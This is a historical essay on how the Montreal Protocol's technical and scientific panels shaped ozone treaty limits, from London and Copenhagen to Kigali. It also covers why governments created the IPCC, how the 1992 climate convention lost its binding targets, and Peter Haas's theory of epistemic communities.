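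Governments nominate TEAP's members, but the members serve as individuals. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* sets out the rules. No member may currently represent a government or take instructions from a government, company or campaign group. Members write their reports by consensus and must record minority views. The panel has about twenty members and five committees beneath it, each with about twenty people. The committees cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. Observers may not attend meetings. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the reports do not go through line-by-line approval by governments.

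The parties already favored going further than the treaty required when they instructed the panels in 1989. They told the technical panel to "explore all options to phasing out the use" of the controlled chemicals, although the treaty then required only a 50 percent cut. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI* reproduces these instructions. In the same week, some eighty governments meeting in Helsinki declared that they would end CFC production and use by 2000.

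### From a request to a new limit

Each round of work begins with a request from the parties. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on establishment and organisation of assessment panels* lists nearly fifty decisions between 1989 and 2025 that instruct the panels or change how they work. In 2023, for example, the parties chose subjects for the reports due in 2026. They also passed a decision on stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposed way of cooling the planet with reflective particles. The science panel's new report covers the effect of such particles on ozone, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which helps produce the report.

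The assessment takes about three years. In NOAA's timetable for the 2026 report, second drafts were due in January and outside reviewers had them in April. The authors met in Geneva in July to settle the summary, and the full report goes to the Ozone Secretariat on 31 December.

Any party may then propose new limits, which the Secretariat has to circulate six months before the meeting that decides on them. TEAP proposes nothing itself, and its terms of reference state that it "does not recommend policy". According to the Ozone Secretariat's draft record, Ashley Woodcock, speaking for the panel in July 2026, told delegates that its advice was always policy-neutral, but added that regulators' decisions and delays could affect which alternatives were available. Neutral advice can still be powerful, because once experts from industry have reported that companies can give up nearly all of a chemical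 by a certain year, a delegate who wants a later date has to explain why.

At the last step, the parties can change the treaty in two ways. The first, an adjustment, changes the limits or dates for a chemical the protocol already controls. Under Article 2, paragraph 9, the parties base adjustments on the assessments made under Article 6, so the panels' work is part of the legal procedure. The parties try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both developing and industrial countries. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

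Adding a new chemical or institution requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Ratification can take years. The parties adopted the most recent amendment, the Kigali Amendment, under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention (UK government, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2024). Ten years after its adoption, 23 of the 198 parties had not ratified it.

A government that ratified the 1987 protocol had therefore agreed in advance to later limits, though only for the eight chemicals on the original list.

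### London, Copenhagen and the test of the dates

The main treaty changes up to 1992, and the 2016 Kigali amendment, each followed panel reports. The dates below apply to industrial countries, and some bans allow exemptions for essential uses.

| Meeting | What the panels had reported | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double under the 1987 limits; industry could cut the main CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000 | Main CFCs and halons to zero by 2000 | Adds other CFCs and carbon tetrachloride (zero by 2000) and methyl chloroform (zero by 2005); creates a fund for developing countries |
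| Copenhagen, 1992 | Ozone was also falling over populated latitudes in spring and summer; industrial countries could end nearly all use between 1995 and 1997 | Halons to zero by 1994; CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996 | Adds HCFCs (zero by 2030) and methyl bromide (freeze from 1995) |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFC emissions were growing by about 7 per cent a year; alternatives existed for many uses | None | Adds HFCs (cut by 85 per cent by 2036) |

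For example, a country that consumed 40,000 tonnes of the main CFCs in 1986 could have consumed 20,000 tonnes in 1999 under the original protocol. The London schedule would have reduced that limit to 6,000 tonnes, and the Copenhagen schedule would have reduced it to zero.

How closely the parties' decisions matched the reports is better evidence of influence than the order of dates, which proves little here, as with the IPCC's reports and the climate agreements. In 1991 TEAP estimated that industrial countries could feasibly end CFC use between 1995 and 1997, and the parties chose 1996. They could have chosen a later date and justified it as caution.

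The panels' influence in London is harder to establish. Governments had already set the year 2000 as their goal in the Helsinki declaration, and the European Community had announced the same goal in March 1989, before any panel reported. The reports probably did more to lengthen the list of chemicals. In 1989 the science panel found that the Antarctic ozone hole would not close until chlorine fell to about two parts per billion, and that CFC cuts alone would not achieve this. Carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two common industrial chemicals left out of the 1987 text, would also have to be eliminated. In the Helsinki declaration, governments had promised only to reduce such chemicals as soon as feasible.

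Research flights, as well as panel reports, helped bring about the Copenhagen agreement. In February 1992, after the flights had found high levels of chlorine monoxide over the far north, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would end CFC production by the end of 1995. Bush would have found it harder to promise that date if industry experts had just reported that nobody could meet it.

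### Why companies told the panel the truth

In 1979 two studies estimated how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that a cut of 25 per cent was the most the country could achieve at any price, while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the limit at 50 per cent. Ten years later the protocol's technical panel estimated that a cut of more than 95 per cent was possible. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, explains the difference in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), an article in Issues in Science and Technology.

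Both 1979 studies relied on industry surveys and interviews, and the Academy's committee also included a few industry experts. The people who knew most about refrigerators and solvents worked for companies that did not want regulation, and both studies supported the industry's view that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous. Advocates of regulation lacked the technical knowledge to contradict it.

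The organizers of the 1989 panel decided early that most of the expertise they needed was in private companies. They divided the work by industrial use, with separate groups for refrigeration, solvents, foams, aerosols and halons, and each group judged particular technologies for particular tasks. Most members came from companies that used the chemicals. Until 1990, the panel excluded experts from CFC manufacturers because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction.

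Companies sent good people to the working groups because they needed help making the cuts. The 1987 protocol had just made 50 per cent cuts legally binding, and American firms, which no longer used CFCs in most spray cans, had only the harder uses left to cut. Many governments were also calling for deeper cuts. A working group gave a company access to more expertise than even the largest firm could assemble alone. It also offered protection from antitrust law, which normally discourages competitors from planning together. Members learned where new markets were opening and gained standing among the best engineers in their field. Some persuaded others in their industry to switch.

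This arrangement created a risk that a company would use the panel to promote its own product. Parson reports that organizers countered it by choosing members with overlapping knowledge and conflicting interests. An engineer who exaggerated the merits of one solvent faced another who sold a different one. Makers of substitutes all gained from a rapid change, but the panel also included users, who would pay for it if it came too fast.

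Parson reduces the explanation to three conditions:

- The technical problem has to be hard enough that a group drawn from several organizations can solve what one company cannot, and narrow enough that organizers know whom to invite.
- The members must know enough about one another's work to catch false claims, and their commercial interests must differ enough to give them a reason to do so.
- Taking part must bring companies some private benefit, usually help in meeting regulations that exist or that they expect. But the stakes for individual firms must not be so high that members spend their time maneuvering against each other.

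This reverses the order in the linear model. The regulation came first and gave companies a reason to reveal and develop what was possible. The panel's work then made further regulation easier. Parson writes that companies' reductions stayed so consistently ahead of the legal limits that the regulations almost appeared superfluous, although companies would have had much less reason to make the reductions without them.

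The comparison between 1979 and 1989 does not prove this by itself, because technology had advanced in those ten years and DuPont had resumed work on substitutes before the treaty existed. A comparison between TEAP's own tasks is more convincing, because the rules and the institution stayed the same while the companies' incentives changed. Parson found that when members believed they could still block further controls, the panel failed to attract serious participants and its reports were technically weak. His account also allows for rules to have an effect before they exist, since companies responded to limits they only expected. But the expectation had to be credible, and in 1989 it was credible because the treaty already included a 50 per cent cut.

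None of this applies to the atmospheric science, because chemists had worked out how chlorine destroys ozone long before any treaty and did not need a company's permission to measure it. Regulation produced the knowledge of how to comply, which governments had lacked when they argued about costs in the early 1980s.

### Methyl bromide

The parties met more resistance when they applied the same procedure to methyl bromide, a pesticide. Farmers inject it into the soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other valuable crops. It also releases bromine, which destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine does. The parties added methyl bromide to the protocol at their 1992 Copenhagen meeting, and in 1997 they agreed that industrial countries would end its use by 2005.

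The parties let a country request a critical-use exemption for methyl bromide if its growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the chemical would cause a significant market disruption. The test for CFCs was stricter because a use had to be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, so commercial loss alone did not qualify. TEAP's methyl bromide committee reviewed each request and advised the parties on how much to allow.

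In the 1990s the methyl bromide committee reported that alternatives existed for the great majority of the chemical's uses. The United States nevertheless requested an exemption for 2005, the year its use was supposed to reach zero, equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The parties failed to agree on exemptions at their regular meeting in 2003, so they held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 and granted most of the US request. They also ordered a review of the committee. Three decisions in the Ozone Secretariat's list, all from 2004, mention the methyl bromide committee in their titles, and no title mentions any other committee. Two of the three concern its working procedures and terms of reference.

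In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), a study of these negotiations, the sociologist Brian Gareau argues that the parties had treated CFCs as a shared danger that justified precaution, but that the debate over methyl bromide focused on the market position of particular growers, especially strawberry farmers in California. American delegates answered the committee's general findings with claims about local soils, pests and profits that only the growers could supply. Gareau links this change to a wider shift toward free-market ideas in environmental policy.

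The part about knowledge is convincing and fits Parson's conditions well. A grower who showed that the alternatives to methyl bromide failed could keep using it, so the rule rewarded growers for reporting failure. By contrast, companies that found an alternative to CFCs had solved an expensive problem. Methyl bromide users were also thousands of farms rather than a few dozen manufacturers, and whether a substitute worked depended on the field.

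Commercial interests explain the American positions better than general free-market ideas do, because a government with the same ideas about markets took opposite positions on two kinds of chemical. In 2007, while the United States was still seeking exemptions to use methyl bromide on strawberries, it supported an adjustment that brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs by ten years. HCFCs are substitutes for CFCs that damage the ozone layer less, and American companies were ready to sell replacements for them.

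The panel's advice probably still had some effect. American exemptions fell from about 9,500 tonnes for 2005 to fewer than 300 tonnes for 2016, the last year the country used any. Growers' resistance delayed the end of these exemptions by about a decade, but specialists had to review the requests every year, and the requests shrank as the alternatives improved. In November 2026 the parties decided that the committee would normally need to report only every two years. Fumigation of traded goods against pests remains exempt.

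### Kigali and a gas that does not harm ozone

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine or bromine and barely affect ozone, so companies adopted them to replace CFCs and HCFCs. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so the protocol's success created a new problem. In 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

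This time the proposal came before the most important assessment. Small island states and the three North American countries proposed amendments on HFCs in 2009, and the parties negotiated for seven years before reaching agreement. The science panel reported in 2014 that HFC emissions might reach 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2050 if nothing changed. Some developing countries objected that the alternatives might not work in very hot climates. Between 2014 and 2016, the parties repeatedly asked TEAP to examine alternatives, including for hot climates. They addressed the objection in the final text by giving a group of countries including India and the Gulf states a later schedule, and by allowing exemptions for some equipment in the hottest places.

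| Group | First limit | Final cut from its baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries | 2019 | 85 per cent by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80 per cent by 2045 |
| India, the Gulf states and some others | 2028 | 85 per cent by 2047 |

The Secretariat now projects that, without the amendment, HFC emissions would have grown from 1.45 billion tonnes in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050, about half the upper figure from 2014. It expects the amendment to prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) gives the science panel's 2022 estimate as 0.3 to 0.5 °C. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets.

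Governments chose to regulate HFCs under the Montreal Protocol instead of the climate convention because the protocol controls what companies make and sell rather than what they emit. Substitutes for many uses of HFCs also already existed. The protocol had assessment panels, a fund, and nearly thirty years of experience with the same industries. A new institution would have had to develop these before it could act on a panel's finding.

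### The ozone layer in 2026, and decisions the parties have put off

The science panel's last full assessment, from 2022, projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if governments keep their present policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports these dates and adds that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since about 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The executive summary of the 2026 assessment runs to 55 pages, and the full report is due at the end of December.

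The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of recovery. The 2025 hole was among the weakest in more than two decades, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. It estimates that the 2026 hole, which averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the atmosphere still held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

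The 2022 assessment found that chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, were escaping in larger amounts than expected. The protocol exempts feedstocks from its limits because factories were supposed to use them up. According to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these emissions and space debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that the parties had the feedstock finding in 2025 but postponed a decision.

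Something similar has happened with HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacture that warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. In 2024 the science and technology panels reported that measured emissions exceeded what countries had declared, and the resulting talks were among the most heated of that year's meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The gap remained in November 2026. The parties encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis. More study may be useful, since nobody has fully explained the discrepancy, but it also lets governments avoid arguing about who is responsible.

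The parties do not simply follow the advice on funding either. TEAP first estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.75 billion from the treaty's fund for 2027 to 2029 (Refindustry, *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector*, 2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

Governments can also decline to ask the panels for information. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking them for more on nitrous oxide, which it described as the last ozone-depleting substance the protocol does not control. Most human emissions of the gas come from farming. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Lesotho withdrew the proposal as soon as it had presented it, but delegates argued about it anyway, and some insisted that the gas was outside the treaty's scope. The science panel already covers nitrous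 oxide in its regular reports. But TEAP works on what the parties request, and without a request it will not determine how farmers could emit less.

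## Climate from 1985 to 1992: why governments created the IPCC and what treaty followed

In 1985 Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, hoped that governments would do for the climate what they had just begun to do for the ozone layer, and UNEP's long-range plan of that year called for a climate convention. Governments first set up a panel to study the problem, the IPCC, which met for the first time in November 1988. In May 1992 states adopted a climate convention with no binding limits on emissions.

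### From Villach to the first IPCC session

Carbon dioxide and several other gases warm the earth's surface by absorbing heat that would otherwise escape to space. Measurements in Hawaii showed that carbon dioxide rose from about 315 parts per million in 1957 to about 350 in 1988. In October 1985, researchers convened by UNEP, WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions at Villach, Austria, concluded that the world could warm more in the first half of the 21st century than at any time in human history. Hecht and Tirpak write in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* that the participants had new evidence that methane, CFCs and other trace gases added a great deal to the effect of carbon dioxide. All the gases together could reach the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide by about 2030.

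The scientists at Villach spoke only for themselves, and most came from developed countries. They suggested that their three sponsors form a small task force, which could start work on a global convention if necessary. The sponsors responded in July 1986 by creating the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each named two experts to it. The group had no budget and no defined list of questions (Agrawala 1997, *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*). Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and one of its six members, told Agrawala that it had "no money and no muscle". The group did not have to report to any government, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies.

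Tolba had meanwhile written to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. Federal agencies debated the reply in 1986 on a joint board for climate policy. Most opposed negotiating a convention, because senior officials considered the evidence incomplete and contradictory and expected any action to be expensive. The Department of Energy also objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. EPA and the State Department favored a convention, but suggested that governments might first conduct their own scientific assessment. All the agencies could accept an assessment, so the United States proposed an "intergovernmental mechanism" to produce one.

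WMO's member states took up the idea at their congress in May 1987. Early in June, WMO's Executive Council asked its secretary-general to work with UNEP on an intergovernmental mechanism to assess the size, timing and effects of climate change. American and WMO officials spent the next months designing it, and in March 1988 WMO invited governments to take part. The IPCC first met in Geneva that November and elected Bolin chair. At Tolba's suggestion, it formed three working groups. Britain chaired the group on science, the Soviet Union the one on impacts and the United States the one on possible responses.

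Michael Oppenheimer, an American atmospheric scientist who campaigned for a convention, gave a different account in 1989. He wrote that a 1987 workshop in Bellagio led to a large conference in Toronto in June 1988, which gave impetus to the IPCC. The Toronto participants called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. But as Agrawala points out, WMO had asked for the panel several months before Bellagio and a year before Toronto. The hot American summer of 1988 also came too late to explain the decision, though it may have increased interest in the panel.

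### The evidence that some officials wanted delay

Alan Hecht and Dennis Tirpak, both EPA officials when they published their history in 1995, had attended the agencies' discussion of Tolba's letter. They write that some agencies saw an assessment as a way to "buy time" before making serious policy decisions, while others saw it as a necessary step towards a treaty, like the scientific assessments of ozone. In an endnote, they say that they have "a clear record of the discussion" and that at least some agencies supported the panel partly because they thought it "would slow down the push for a climate convention".

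The claim is careful and first-hand, but they do not name the agencies or quote the record. EPA had also been on the other side of the argument, which may have affected how they saw their opponents' motives. But Hecht had worked on one of the early designs for the panel, so he had no obvious reason to invent an origin that would discredit it.

Agrawala also concludes that the proposal let the administration buy time, but he relies on Hecht and Tirpak for much of his account of the meeting. None of the interviews he cites is with an official from an agency that opposed a convention, so the interviews do not independently confirm this conclusion. He suggests another motive for the Department of Energy, which was running its own climate assessment. That assessment competed with the Villach workshops for the same scientists, and department officials had tried with little success to promote it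 at Villach.

According to a March 1988 diplomatic cable, among declassified records posted by the National Security Archive (2026), senior State Department official William Nitze told UNEP's governing council that the United States would not consider a convention until more was known about the effects of climate change and the possible responses. He also strongly supported an intergovernmental panel. The official American position before the panel existed was therefore to study the problem first and consider a treaty later. Nitze's own department had favored a convention in 1986, so the more cautious agencies had evidently prevailed. The cable cannot show whether those agencies wanted more knowledge or only more time.

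Some years later, Nitze gave a further motive in a letter to Oppenheimer, which is known only at second hand. He said the government had seen the panel partly as a way to stop activist scientists from controlling the policy agenda. In *How the IPCC Got Started*, Oppenheimer adds that he suspects the Reagan administration expected most scientists to take years to reach a conclusion and then to express it obscurely. Oppenheimer's group held its main workshops in the autumn of 1987, so concern about them could explain why Washington kept supporting the panel in 1988, but not why it proposed one in 1986.

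The historian Spencer Weart goes further in *International Cooperation* (2026), part of the American Institute of Physics's history of climate science, writing that the requirement for every government to agree to the panel's reports was meant as "a recipe for paralysis". Agrawala's account casts doubt on whether this was the original plan. The British-led science group proposed the summaries for policymakers in February 1989, and the IPCC did not add line-by-line approval to its formal rules until 1993. Governments did approve the 1990 summaries, but peer review was still informal and the founders had left much of the procedure unsettled.

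### Trust, control and the weakness of the advisory group

People who wanted a treaty also had good reasons to want an intergovernmental panel. When a colleague asked Bolin whether another assessment was worthwhile, he replied that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part. The advisory group could not win that trust. One close observer compared its members to private consultants to the heads of the three sponsoring organizations. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries, attended the IPCC's first session, but 48 attended the session that completed the first assessment in 1990.

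Despite their membership, some developing countries disliked the plan for one body to both assess the science and debate responses, according to INGSA. They feared that Western countries, which dominated climate research, would use that position to dictate the terms of any policy.

American officials also wanted to limit Tolba's influence. He had dominated the ozone negotiations, alienating some Latin American allies of the United States. Agrawala reports that both WMO and the United States tried to stop him from taking over climate policy in the same way, which helps to explain why WMO and UNEP became joint sponsors. Tora Skodvin, in a chapter of the book edited by De Pryck and Hulme, also thinks the United States likely wanted to control the process. But this does not by itself show that it wanted delay, because a government may seek control either to prevent a treaty or because it expects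 to negotiate one.

It is also unclear how much progress toward a climate treaty there was to delay in 1986. Agrawala argues that the science of climate change was by then at least as strong as the science of ozone depletion had been when states signed the Vienna Convention. It was probably much stronger than the science of acid rain had been in 1979, when European and North American states signed a convention on air pollution. Influential groups of governments had already wanted treaties on ozone and acid rain, but no such group existed for the climate. Limits on carbon dioxide would affect every economy's energy supply, while limits on CFCs affected a few industries. If Agrawala is right, the lack of a climate treaty in the mid-1980s had more to do with a lack of political support than of scientific consensus.

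### The response-strategies group as a first round of talks

American policy changed after the November 1988 presidential election. George H. W. Bush had promised during the campaign to use the "White House effect" against the greenhouse effect. Early in 1989, a State Department paper held by the National Security Archive argued that governments should weigh responses while research continued, because "we simply cannot wait". The paper noted that the United States chaired the IPCC's working group on response strategies and was about to host its first meeting.

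That working group had to recommend elements for a possible climate convention, an unusual task for part of a scientific panel. The UN General Assembly had asked the IPCC to do this in a resolution on protecting the climate, a version of one Malta proposed in October 1988. No other body was then discussing what such a treaty might contain, so governments sent lawyers and negotiators to the group. Robert Reinstein, later the chief American climate negotiator, recalled hearing that ten of the eleven members of the Japanese delegation at the panel's first session came from the trade ministry. His account is in an oral history published by ADST, an organization that interviews former American diplomats. The IPCC's leaders did not require peer review of the group's report because they did not think the standards of a scientific journal could apply to it.

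American officials prepared for these meetings as they would for treaty talks. In a memorandum of August 1989, the State Department proposed a framework convention like the one signed in Vienna, with broad principles, continuing research and no detailed provisions on enforcement or money. Another memorandum, written before the group's October meeting, instructed the American participants to press for market mechanisms and as much national flexibility as possible. In February 1990, at a seminar in Washington, White House and Justice Department lawyers presented a "comprehensive approach" that would count all greenhouse gases together. It would have let countries claim credit for CFC cuts that the Montreal Protocol already required. The European Community objected, and the United States eventually dropped CFCs from the proposal.

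Skodvin cites research supporting two opposite views of this arrangement. The United States reportedly used its position as chair to advertise its domestic efforts and to argue that nothing further was urgent. But the working group may also have protected the scientists, since governments that could argue about policy there had less need to argue about it in the science group.

The separation was incomplete. When the full panel met in Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990 to adopt its report, governments bargained over the wording as if the treaty talks had already begun. India, speaking for the developing countries, insisted on language blaming industrial countries for the problem, and oil exporters wanted the word "safe" before every mention of nuclear power. Reinstein remembered a half-hour break at midnight on the last day, when about six people gathered on the stage with Bolin to work out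 how to put a report together. The delegates finished after three in the morning.

Tolba and WMO had hoped that a small group of legal and technical experts would turn the IPCC's work into a convention, as UNEP had done for ozone. Brazil and Mexico opposed this. Developing countries had played little part in the first assessment, and these two governments believed that climate policy was a question of economic development that technical bodies should not settle. They wanted the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, to take charge, and the United States came to support them. In December 1990 the Assembly created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee and asked it to finish a convention in time for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. From then on, the IPCC and the negotiating committee were separate bodies with different sponsors.

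### What the 1990 assessment said about human influence

The first working group was confident that human activity was substantially increasing the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the earth. The group expected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade if governments did nothing. That was faster than any warming in the past 10,000 years, and three times the maximum rate that the Bellagio workshop had proposed in 1987. At that rate, the temperature would be about 1 °C higher by 2025 and 3 °C higher before the end of the twenty-first century. The group estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the surface by 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

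The scientists were much less certain that greenhouse warming was already visible. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6 °C over the previous hundred years, broadly as the models predicted, but natural variations in climate could be equally large. Most of the rise might therefore be natural, or natural cooling and other human influences might have hidden a larger greenhouse warming. The scientists wrote in the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* that "unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect" was unlikely for a decade or more. They named clouds, oceans, polar ice sheets and the natural absorption of greenhouse gases as the main sources of uncertainty.

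The IPCC's *Climate Change* (1992), an update published before the Earth Summit, repeated these conclusions, including the one about detection. It added that particles from sulphur pollution might have offset a significant part of the greenhouse warming in the northern hemisphere in recent decades.

Climate negotiators therefore worked from a prediction, as the ozone negotiators had in 1987. In surveys from the early 1990s that AIP describes, a majority of climate experts thought significant warming was likely, but they put their certainty near the middle of a ten-point scale. About two-thirds thought the evidence was strong enough for governments to start taking steps. The 1992 convention fits the weak version of the claim about consensus if that version requires only agreement that there is a serious risk, but it is an exception if the claim requires agreement that people have already changed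 the climate.

### How the convention lost its binding targets

The negotiating committee first met in February 1991 and elected the French diplomat Jean Ripert as chair. The European Community wanted specific, binding emissions targets and dates, as in the Montreal Protocol, while the United States wanted a general framework like the Vienna Convention. It had already resisted a deadline for stabilizing emissions, with support from Japan and the Soviet Union, at a 1989 ministerial conference in Noordwijk, the Netherlands.

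Bush's chief of staff John Sununu, budget director Richard Darman and chief economist Michael Boskin had the most influence on the American position. They doubted that the evidence justified the cost of cutting emissions. William Reilly, then head of EPA, later recalled Sununu telling the cabinet that the climate models were fundamentally flawed. In 1990 Boskin's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a switch to less polluting energy would cost the country between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. The lower figure was nearly forty times what EPA had expected the Montreal Protocol to cost. The council had helped make the economic case for the ozone treaty in 1987.

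Other American experts disagreed about the cost. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in February 1991 that the United States could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by roughly 30 per cent within 25 years at minimal cost. Hecht and Tirpak consider this disagreement a compelling reason for the government to resist targets, since nobody could tell it what meeting them would cost.

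The Americans also thought some European promises were easier to keep than they looked. Germany offered to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 to 30 per cent by 2005, but it had just absorbed East Germany, where it was closing old and inefficient factories and power stations. Reinstein estimated that these closures alone would cut emissions by about 20 per cent. Hecht and Tirpak argue that for many European governments the targets had become a symbol of leadership and a way to challenge the United States.

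In 1991 Japan suggested a compromise called "pledge and review", in which each country would state what it intended to do and others would examine its progress. Environmental groups mocked it as "hedge and retreat", and developing countries rejected it. But states adopted something similar in Paris in 2015.

In April 1992 American estimates showed that existing programs would bring the country's emissions in 2000 to within 1.5 to 6 per cent of stabilization. Other governments assumed that the United States could now accept the European target. The Bush administration still refused, because a binding target would force it to act if faster economic growth or cheaper fuel raised emissions. Bush had also refused to commit to attending the Earth Summit until he had a satisfactory text. Michael Howard, the British environment minister, flew to Washington, and British negotiators drafted a deliberately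 convoluted paragraph at the State Department. Bush accepted it and telephoned other leaders to ask for their support.

States adopted the convention on 9 May 1992, and 154 of them signed it in Rio the following month. Its objective is to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but it does not say what that level is. The duties under it differ between groups of countries:

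| Who | Legal duty | Left without a binding figure |
|---|---|---|
| All parties | Report emissions, prepare national programs and cooperate in research | Any limit on emissions |
| Industrial countries | Adopt policies to limit emissions and report on them | The aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 |
| The richest industrial countries | Help developing countries pay for reports and agreed measures | How much each country must give |

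A rich country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and 110 million in 2000 would therefore have missed the aim without breaking the treaty, as long as it had adopted policies and reported on them. The convention has no mechanism to enforce even those duties. The parties can revise their commitments in light of new science, but they have no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which can bind a country that voted against them.

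### Whether the panel delayed the treaty or helped to produce it

Ripert gave the strongest testimony in the panel's favor, telling Agrawala in 1997 that states could not have negotiated and signed the convention without the IPCC. He said that the panel had educated officials and that the scientists' agreement, reaffirmed just before Rio, had pushed the talks towards a conclusion. He also credited Bolin, who addressed every session of the negotiating committee, and the response-strategies group, whose first attempt at the elements of a treaty gave the negotiators something to start from.

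Ripert, whom Agrawala treats as a witness with no stake in the IPCC, had chaired its committee on developing countries and attended meetings of its response-strategies group, so he was partly judging his own work. Hecht and Tirpak's account also casts doubt on the time saved. Many industrial countries hoped to leave the first negotiating session with a draft based on the response-strategies group's report, but 76 speakers took up the first three days and delegates then argued about procedure. According to Hughes, a scholar of the IPCC, Peter Haas thinks the intergovernmental design stifles networks of experts.

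Ripert's claim about education is more persuasive because it explains why dozens of governments that had shown little interest in the climate in 1988 were ready to negotiate two years later. The scientific report alone does not explain this. Governments could have read a report by six independent experts, but their own officials would not have been in the room while others argued over its conclusions. Public alarm after the summer of 1988 and the deadline of the Earth Summit also pushed governments towards a treaty.

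The United States is a better case for judging the report's own effect, because it was the most important reluctant state and its position is well documented.

| Date | Position on a convention | Position on binding targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Most agencies opposed to negotiations | Not yet at issue |
| March 1988 | More study needed first | Not yet at issue |
| Late 1989 | Offers to host talks once the IPCC has reported | Opposed |
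| August 1990 | IPCC completes its first assessment | |
| February 1991 | Wants a framework convention ready for Rio | Opposed |
| May 1992 | Accepts the convention | Opposed |

The biggest change in the US position, from wanting more study to offering to host negotiations, came before the IPCC had reported anything. Hecht and Tirpak attribute it to the 1988 election. They also write that the scientific report triggered the convention process. This is true of the timing, because the United States had made the report's completion a condition for starting talks. That condition postponed formal negotiations until 1991. It also meant that, once the report was complete, the United States could no longer cite the need for an assessment as a reason to wait.

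The officials who hoped to buy time therefore gained a few years at most, when a treaty had little chance anyway. Governments then agreed on a framework convention after fifteen months of formal negotiation, compared with about three years for the Vienna Convention. The climate convention probably came sooner because so many governments took part in the panel.

The 1990 report did not change the United States' opposition to binding limits. The ozone treaty's technical panel had made deeper cuts easier to accept by showing what companies could do and when, but it had the advantage of working after limits existed. The IPCC's nearest equivalent in 1990 was the response-strategies group, made up mainly of negotiators and lawyers, who could not agree on what governments should do or what it would cost.

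## Theories of when experts influence treaties, 1992 to 2006

Scientists took an active part in both the ozone and the climate talks, yet the two treaties bind states very differently. In 1992, the year states adopted the climate convention, the political scientist Peter Haas published a general theory of when experts change what governments agree to. A few years later, a group of researchers based at Harvard studied scientific assessments, including little-known ones, and asked how many had influenced anybody.

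### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, argued that on technical problems officials often do not know which outcome would serve their country. Whoever explains the problem to them can therefore change what they want. Many scholars of international politics instead took states' interests as given and explained treaties by the distribution of power. Haas set out to explain differences like the one between Britain and the United States in the 1980s, when they faced similar risks from ozone loss but wanted opposite things.

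His explanation centers on epistemic communities, networks of professionals with recognized expertise who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces a problem and which policies would change it;
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid;
- a common policy aim, on which they work because they think people will be better off for it.

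A profession usually has the second and third of these without the rest. Economists, for example, are a profession, but Haas thought the Keynesians among them could form an epistemic community. Campaigners share values but may disagree about causes. Haas also suggested a way to tell experts from an interest group. If new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, the experts would withdraw from the policy debate, while the interest group would carry on. The experts do not have to be natural scientists, and they do not have to be right. Haas was interested in their political influence and wrote that they "do not necessarily generate truth".

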